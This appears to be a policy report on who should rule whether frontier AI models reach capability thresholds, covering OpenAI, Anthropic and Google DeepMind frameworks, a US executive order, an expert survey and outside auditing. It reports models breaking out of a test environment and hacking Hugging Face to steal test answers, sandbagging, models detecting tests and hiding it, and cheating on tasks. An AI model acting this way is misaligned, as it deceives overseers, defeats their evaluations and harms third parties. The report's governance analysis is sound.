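# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model has reached a capability level

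## What is decided when a model is said to have reached a capability level?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies, governments and the parties to some contracts now attach consequences, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release, to what such a model can do. They usually do this by defining a capability level, which is a stated degree of ability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A capability level becomes a capability threshold once a rule, policy or contract attaches a consequence to it. Somebody then has to decide whether a given model has reached the threshold. That decision is a determination, and the person or body whose determination counts is the adjudicator.

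Three labels with consequences attached were in use in late 2026:

- "Critical", in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), marks (in cybersecurity) a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown software flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved.
- "Covered frontier model", in US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, marks a model above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
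- "Systemic risk", in the EU's AI Act, marks a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer performs.

The European figure measures computing power rather than ability, which makes the ruling much easier because it mostly requires counting operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ranks the options by how well they track danger. Computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, so the paper recommends it only as a first filter. At the other end of the ranking are thresholds for risk itself, such as the US aviation rule that a failure which prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly that reliably. Capability thresholds fall in between, and most developers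 use them, but deciding whether a model has reached one takes judgment.

### Five jobs

People often speak of "deciding" that a model is dangerous as though it were one act. It involves five jobs:

1. Writing the threshold: choosing the level and the words that describe it.
2. Producing evidence: running evaluations, which are structured tests or studies of what a model can do, and compiling the results.
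3. Ruling: saying whether this model has reached the threshold. This is the adjudicator's job.
4. Attaching the consequence: settling what follows from the ruling.
5. Hearing an appeal: reconsidering the ruling when somebody affected disputes it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does the first four itself. Its safety framework is a published policy that names capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. An internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the accounts of possible harm behind the thresholds, receives the test results and judges whether a model has crossed one. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, but that is not the same as appealing a ruling.

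The American order also combines separate jobs, perhaps by accident of drafting. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to build a classified testing process and "determine the threshold" for a covered model. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency. Read strictly, this means the Director sets the threshold, but a looser reading would also have the Director decide whether each model meets it. The order is clearer on appeals, since it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

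Setting a threshold and judging whether a model has reached it require different qualifications. Where to set the threshold depends partly on how much danger a society will accept for how much benefit, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. Whether a particular model has reached the threshold is a question of fact, on which a legislature has no special authority. Combining the two jobs is also risky, because a body that does both can avoid an unwelcome result either by finding that the model falls short or by rewording the threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was redrafting its framework in August 2026, just after concluding that its model Astra might have reached Critical. This isn't evidence of evasion. OpenAI went on to rate Astra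 Critical, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) was still citing the April 2025 wording when a cheaper model got the same rating in late October. But outsiders have to trust that a body doing both jobs is acting in good faith.

### Why test scores do not settle the ruling

Capability thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, not a score on a test. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Its High level for biology, which is lower than Critical, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test establishes how many systems count as "many" or how much help counts as "meaningful".

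Tests provide indirect evidence of whether a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI runs automated evaluations and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. Slower studies involving human experts, laboratory work or outside testers can then check the result. The decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

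A test score can understate or overstate what a model can do. A low score may mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. Better prompts, tools and surrounding software keep appearing, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. A model might also do worse on a test than in real use, which is known as sandbagging. A high score may mean that the answers were in the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws because it was worried about such contamination. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system before OpenAI decided whether it had reached the capability level.

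Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes anchoring each threshold to a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For biological weapons, that might mean having the model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. These tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier ones. A model that fails an easier test would very probably fail the limit eval too, so the adjudicator can say "not reached" with some confidence, but a pass doesn't settle whether the model has reached the threshold. As models improve and pass more of the easier tests, fewer of those tests can rule the threshold out. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the open questions in *Thresholds for Frontier AI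 Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Aaluation can therefore lead to a third finding besides "reached" and "not reached", which is that the level "cannot be ruled out" because the evidence shows neither that the model has the ability nor that it lacks it. Evidence of absence is much harder to get, since one successful attack proves an ability, while repeated failures may only show that the testers lacked skill. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and 25 days later it found that Astra met the threshold.

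When the evidence is inconclusive, what happens next depends on the burden of proof. If a rule restricts only models shown to have reached the level, a model with inconclusive test results can be released, but if it restricts every model not shown to fall short, the same results mean the model is restricted. A developer can choose the second rule for itself. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical.

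### When to rule "reached"

An adjudicator can make two kinds of error. A miss is ruling that a model falls short of a threshold it has reached. A false alarm is ruling that a model has reached a threshold when it has not. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the model has reached the threshold. Let F be how much worse a false alarm is than the correct ruling, and let M be the same for a miss.

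Ruling "reached" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Ruling "not reached" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. The first is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm causes the public a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 9. The public's cut-off is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose also that the developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm, because the delayed product is its own, but only 1 of the 9 units from a miss, because the victims of an attack are mostly other people. Its cut-off is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The public and the developer look at the same tests and agree that p is 0.3.

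| Who rules | F borne | M borne | Cut-off | Expected cost of "reached" | Expected cost of "not reached" | Ruling at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Reached |
| The developer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Not reached |

The two disagree only because they bear different consequences from each kind of mistake, not because either has misread the evidence or is lying. Some difference of this kind seems hard to avoid for the gravest harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and no company would bear all of that itself.

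The decision-maker's cut-off can also be lower than the public's. An official who takes the full blame for a miss but feels only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm would have a cut-off of 0.1/9.1, or about 0.01. At p = 0.05, that official would restrain a model that the public, on these numbers, would rather have. Needless restraint reduces a company's revenue and also deprives defenders of a useful tool, since the ability that finds software flaws for attackers finds them for defenders too.

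In the example, the public and the developer disagree only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. Evidence that moves p outside that range makes them agree, even though their stakes differ. So better testing can partly make up for a biased adjudicator, and the bias matters most when the tests are least conclusive.

The formula also shows why "cannot be ruled out" is a useful finding. F depends on the consequence. If extra monitoring burdens the public a tenth as much as a needless halt, and failing to monitor a dangerous model would do the same damage as before, the cut-off for monitoring is about 0.01 instead of 0.1. Less burdensome precautions should therefore start on much weaker evidence than more burdensome ones. OpenAI acted roughly this way in August, when it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, well before it made a final determination.

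The formula helps identify whether two adjudicators disagree about the model, the size of the harms, or whose harms count. It does not produce a verdict mechanically, because nobody has a reliable method for estimating p, and M is a guess about events that have not happened.

### Which way the bias runs

Whether a developer wants to rule late depends on the consequences of the label. Suppose that ruling "reached" imposes an extra loss T on the adjudicator whether or not the ruling is correct, for example because the label carries permanent reporting duties. The cut-off becomes (F + T)/(F + M). For the developer in the example, with F and M both at 1, a loss of 0.6 raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8. If the label instead brings a gain of 0.6, T is -0.6 and the cut-off falls to 0.2. At p = 0.3, the same company with the same evidence would deny reaching a level that brought duties and claim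 one that brought money or prestige.

Reaching a safety threshold mostly brings duties for the developer, so researchers worry that a model will be ruled to have reached one too late. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage artificially low estimates of risk. If a contract pays a developer when its model reaches a milestone, or an announcement is meant to impress investors, the concern would be that the developer claims the level too early. An adjudicator who is suitable for one kind of threshold may therefore be a poor choice for another, even when both describe the same ability.

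### Four tests for an adjudicator

Four tests serve to compare the candidates in the rest of this report.

- Independence is how little the adjudicator stands to gain or lose by ruling one way rather than the other. In terms of the formula, its cut-off should be close to the public's. The blame-averse official fails this test as well as the developer.
- Technical access is what the adjudicator may see and use: the model with or without its safeguards, its internals, the training records and the staff who built it.
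- Speed is whether the ruling arrives in time to affect the decision that depends on it, which may be a release or the next stage of training.
- Legitimacy is the degree to which those affected have reason to accept the determination, including those it goes against.

No candidate is likely to do well on all four, because they conflict. The developer has the most access but is the least independent. Everyone else needs the developer's permission or a legal power to compel access, and an evaluator that relies on permission has a reason not to offend the developer. Deep study takes time, but the American order provides for government access for at most 30 days before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners. Appeals add legitimacy but also delay, and because the model is either in use or idle during an appeal, one side gets what it wanted before the appeal is decided.

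An agency with classified knowledge of cyberattacks can judge evidence that it could not safely publish, but its ruling has less legitimacy because outsiders cannot check it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the US framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* draws a contrast with medicines and cars, which do not go through secret tests, but also argues that there is not yet much of a method to hide. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise from export control, where the government published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption and kept its assessment methods classified. That would help with writing the threshold but less with ruling on whether a model has reached it, because nobody can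 read off a model's ability to attack a hardened system the way a manufacturer can read off a bit length.

### What experts have said they would accept

The best available evidence on what specialists consider legitimate is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD's AI policy group. Of the 379 experts invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The survey had separate questions on who should set thresholds and who should verify whether a system exceeds them.

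| Question | Option | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Who should verify crossings? | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| | State actors | 0.89 |
| | AI companies | 0.79 |
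| | Third-party auditors, accredited or not | 0.46 |

The respondents wanted thresholds to be set through a shared process, and they rejected company control over setting them more firmly than anything else in the survey. They preferred to have accredited outsiders verify thresholds, and were much less supportive when accreditation was optional. They agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

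The experts seemed to trust companies to verify thresholds but not to set them, at least partly because the two sets of statements were worded differently. The statements about setting thresholds said "solely", while those about verifying them let a respondent approve several verifiers at once. The score of 0.79 for companies as verifiers is therefore compatible with wanting somebody else to check their work.

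The survey's sample and timing also limit what its figures can support. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of experts, and about six in ten of the respondents who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France. Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that weaknesses in current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (0.67 against 1.46). The survey closed almost two years before any OpenAI model reached Critical, when the question was still hypothetical.

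The survey is also difficult to use for choosing an adjudicator because "verify" can mean producing the evidence or giving the ruling, and an expert might assign those to different bodies. None of the survey's 13 questions covered who should hear an appeal.

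## How do AI developers judge their own models?

The experts in that survey objected most strongly to companies setting thresholds alone, which is roughly how safety frameworks work. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Under these frameworks, the developer sets the threshold and decides whether its own model has reached it. Companies differ in who makes the final decision and in how much outsiders can learn about the reasons for it.

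### Who has the last word

At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the central document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lays down five steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, including their view on whether any model has crossed a threshold.
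2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may go on to develop or release.
4. These two report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without shares in the company who choose some of its directors.
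5. Anthropic publishes the report with sensitive passages removed. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

Anthropic also publishes rulings on individual models in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and abilities.

Anthropic's chief executive judges how dangerous its models are and is also responsible for their sales. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The trust can demand an outside review and approves the reviewer. But a review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redactions in the public report prevent readers from judging its conclusions. If Anthropic failed to notice that a model had crossed the threshold, the outside review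 would not be compulsory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is hardly independent, since the assessment concerns whether Claude models might act against their makers' intentions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Executives can reject its advice. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, and its chair in 2025 had been at the company for five years, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. So the advisers are insiders, and the executives also run the business. The directors who oversee those executives, however, must consider only the company's public mission in safety decisions,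 a condition that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when OpenAI restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release. That promise does not cover models in internal use, although the company did report on Astra before releasing it.

Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, whereas OpenAI uses "critical" only for its top level. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. METR's comparison records promises to draw out a model's full ability in tests, and to halt release or development if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards. However, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)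 scored the industry's policies, neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's had a risk executive comparable to Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's rulings on cyberattack

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, so it did not have to prove the model's ability before applying safeguards. It also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A High rating requires safeguards before release, while the higher rating, Critical, also requires them during development and can therefore interrupt OpenAI's own research.

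The Critical threshold became controversial in July after GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that several specialists thought the models had reached Critical. OpenAI stated in August that it had assessed Sol at High rather than Critical.

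The threshold's wording allows both views. A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, which one break-in does not demonstrate. It can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The July incident looks closer to the second description, but it fits only if Hugging Face was a hardened target and the attack was new. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the matter.

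The next model was Astra, which OpenAI said had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Between the company's "cannot rule out" announcement on 7 August and its ruling of Critical on 1 September, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI based the final ruling on the test scores and expert attacks on hardened software described earlier. Outsiders could compare those published results with the threshold's published wording, but to repeat the tests they would have needed Astra without its safeguards, which only OpenAI could provide.

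### Anthropic's rulings on weapons and AI research

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities. It also concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, reasoning that the model was about as good at such research as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Opus 5.5, and again found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's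 research pace.

The research threshold is the hardest of these to judge. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI abilities are improving, or seem likely to improve, at twice the baseline rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is either the rate the company would expect without much help from AI or the best rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

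Because progress compounds, "twice the rate" means achieving two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a year at twice the rate must also bring an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

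The tests once used to show that a model had not crossed this threshold have become less useful. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Because of its own doubts, Anthropic sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so at least one precaution did not depend on the decision.

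METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The threshold of 2 falls inside the confidence interval, so the measurement alone could not establish whether the speedup had reached it.

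On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the models had probably crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5.5 card had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier.

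While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the amended prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. Whoever decides whether a company has met this threshold therefore has to forecast the company's progress as well as test a model.

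The commercial incentives were mixed. Rapid progress attracts investors, but a finding of danger can prompt regulation, and leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Outsiders could check very little of the reasoning because it depended on unreleased models and internal records. Even METR, which saw much of this material, published under an agreement that let Anthropic remove non-public information.

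### The case for letting developers rule

The research threshold also provides the best argument for leaving rulings to developers. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included the unreleased models, which outsiders could study only because Anthropic let them. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access, also depend on the developer's permission for as long as it can withdraw that access.

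Developers can also judge their models sooner than outsiders can. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the assessment date, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. OpenAI could announce its suspicion about Astra while it was still testing the model, and could restrict the work immediately. Outsiders with permanent access might reduce this delay, but they would still depend on the developer's staff to tell them what was being trained.

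OpenAI classified models as High, and later said it "cannot rule out" Critical, before it had proof. Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on models it had not yet built. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Amodei's list of other costly decisions, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

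This is evidence that developers sometimes rule against their immediate interest. It is weaker evidence that they rule correctly, because they announce false alarms and precautions, while a miss stays hidden until something goes wrong or an outsider gains access. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that it had not always noticed a sharp acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

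The rulings also varied in how much they required of Anthropic. Under CB-1, it mainly had to maintain protections it already had, and no threshold obliged it to delay its next model. A company might well accept the less burdensome rulings and resist a more burdensome one. In the post that announced the delay, Amodei himself called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block both releases and internal use.

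### Developers can rewrite their thresholds

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest protections are now mostly in the recommendations. The company still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk and its own protections are weaker.

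Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument about the consequences of a ruling, but every developer can make it about every other. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry without any single company appearing to have lowered them.

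Removing the automatic pause may have made Anthropic's rulings more honest. A developer requires stronger evidence to rule that a model has reached a threshold when that ruling triggers a pause. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic ruled that it had met the research threshold, though nobody can know what it would have done under the old policy. If this is right, a developer's own ruling is most believable when little depends on it, which makes it poorly suited to thresholds meant to trigger a pause.

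Anthropic also changed the thresholds themselves. In April 2026 it specified that "double" referred to progress in AI abilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that AI tools would not count as doubling progress if they only kept it at its former rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. Its reason was that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, but the decision made the threshold harder to reach in the month before Anthropic applied it in a Risk Report.

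The threshold for new weapons changed too. Under the 2025 version, a model reached it if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of a moderately resourced state. By July 2026, a model had to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars. A model that greatly speeds up a state's experts without replacing the rarest of them might meet the old threshold but not the new one. However, the new version also covers teams much smaller than a state programme, so it is not simply looser.

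Outsiders can debate changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because the company publishes old versions and a log of changes. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both propose the changes and rule on whether a model has reached a capability level. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, which gives it a stronger check on them than on most rulings.

OpenAI has also changed its list of dangers. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass persuasion as a tracked risk and began allowing releases at higher levels of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". OpenAI now has two documents with different lists of dangers, so a model could raise a concern under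 one that the other does not cover.

### The same model could get different rulings

Whether a model is judged to have reached a capability level can depend on who built it. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattack. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack; its four thresholds cover known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. If Anthropic had built Astra, it would have had no cyber threshold to apply, though it might still have taken precautions.

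Even where companies track the same danger, they ask different questions. These are their thresholds for a model that helps relatively unskilled or poorly funded people to make biological weapons, with Google DeepMind's as it stood in December 2025:

| Threshold | Who receives the help | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
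| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | "Significant" help with weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Suppose a model helps a novice make a known poison that could kill dozens of people. Going only by the wording of each company's rule, OpenAI might have to decide that the model has reached the capability level, while Anthropic could decide that the damage would not be catastrophic and Google DeepMind that it would not be severe. Each could be applying its own rule correctly. A customer or government comparing the three rulings would learn as much about the companies' definitions as about their models.

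Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much companies commit to in these frameworks. They scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for the science to mature.

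The widest gap was in governance, where the median score was 20% but the best available practices combined would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and many could still act "as appropriate" where a firm rule would matter most. An outsider who disagrees with a decision made under such a framework will struggle to show that the company broke its own rule.

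The percentages need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The 34% score is for Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's best-documented advantage was its Responsible Scaling Officer, for which it scored 75% when the median company scored zero, but that officer is an employee and makes the final decision with the chief executive.

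## What can outside evaluators establish?

Under the safety frameworks, a developer's own people decide whether a model has reached a capability level, but outsiders supply some of the evidence and occasionally dispute the conclusion. An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer and from government that tests models or reviews the developer's evidence. It usually has less to lose than the developer from an unwelcome ruling, but it also has much less information. Few such organisations exist. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, says there are a few dozen worldwide.

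### Testing, checking and reviewing

Outside evaluators do three kinds of work, and each needs different technical access.

| Task | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Running their own tests | The model, ideally without safeguards and with its reasoning visible, and enough time to use it | That the model can do a particular thing |
| Checking the developer's tests | The test designs, settings and raw results | Whether those tests could have detected the ability |
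| Reviewing the developer's conclusion | Everything behind the ruling, including unreleased models, internal records and staff | Whether the ruling follows from the evidence |

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. It says these teams tested GPT-5 for deception, cyberattacks and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things.

Time is often the main constraint. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before the model's public release, but SecureBio got four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had, and an assessment that short can easily miss a dangerous ability.

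Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Evaluators look for this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their makers, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their reasoning about being tested. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing these suspicions. An evaluator who sees only the answers could mistake deliberate underperformance for inability.

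To check a developer's tests, outside evaluators need documents more than computing time. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, so its staff retrained a version for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. METR (2025) reviewed the method and recommended, among other things, that OpenAI give clear criteria for its thresholds. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with reasons. METR had also compared OpenAI's final paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to its advice on thresholds, but OpenAI asked it to remove that passage because drafts were confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost one way to tell whether its advice had made a difference.

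METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic went further, because METR could check the company's conclusion against unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up the work substantially, so the access seems to have changed some minds. The published version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks and, as METR acknowledges, some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk. The public therefore has to trust METR on part of the argument, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

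### How far to trust an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how dangerous the model is.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mostly of particular systems, in which the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. It matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 the auditor would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, and AAL-4 would be continuous verification strong enough to rule out significant deception. Neither level is technically or organisationally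 feasible yet.

The assurance an adjudicator needs depends on the finding. An AAL-1 audit may be enough for a ruling of "reached". A ruling of "not reached" needs a higher level, because the company may have better surrounding software, or a contrary test result, that the auditor never saw. If the developer wants the label, "reached" also needs the higher level, because the auditor has to search the training records for the test's answers.

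Even a sound finding can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A ruling of "not reached" would then apply only to a specific version of the model with a specific set of tools. Some of Brundage's co-authors have a stake in the proposal because they work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the auditing. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

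### Same model, different scores

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

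If a rule set its threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, Sol would fall short on the lowest figure and pass on the other two. The ruling would therefore depend on how cheating was scored.

There are arguments for each way of scoring a task on which the model cheated. Cheating yields no useful work, so evaluators should arguably count the task as a failure when the threshold is about automating research. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case counting it as a failure understates the model's ability. When the threshold is about cyberattack, finding a way around the rules of a test may even be a sign of the relevant ability. Leaving out cheated attempts can also bias the result, because if a model cheats mostly on hard tasks, the remaining tasks are easier.

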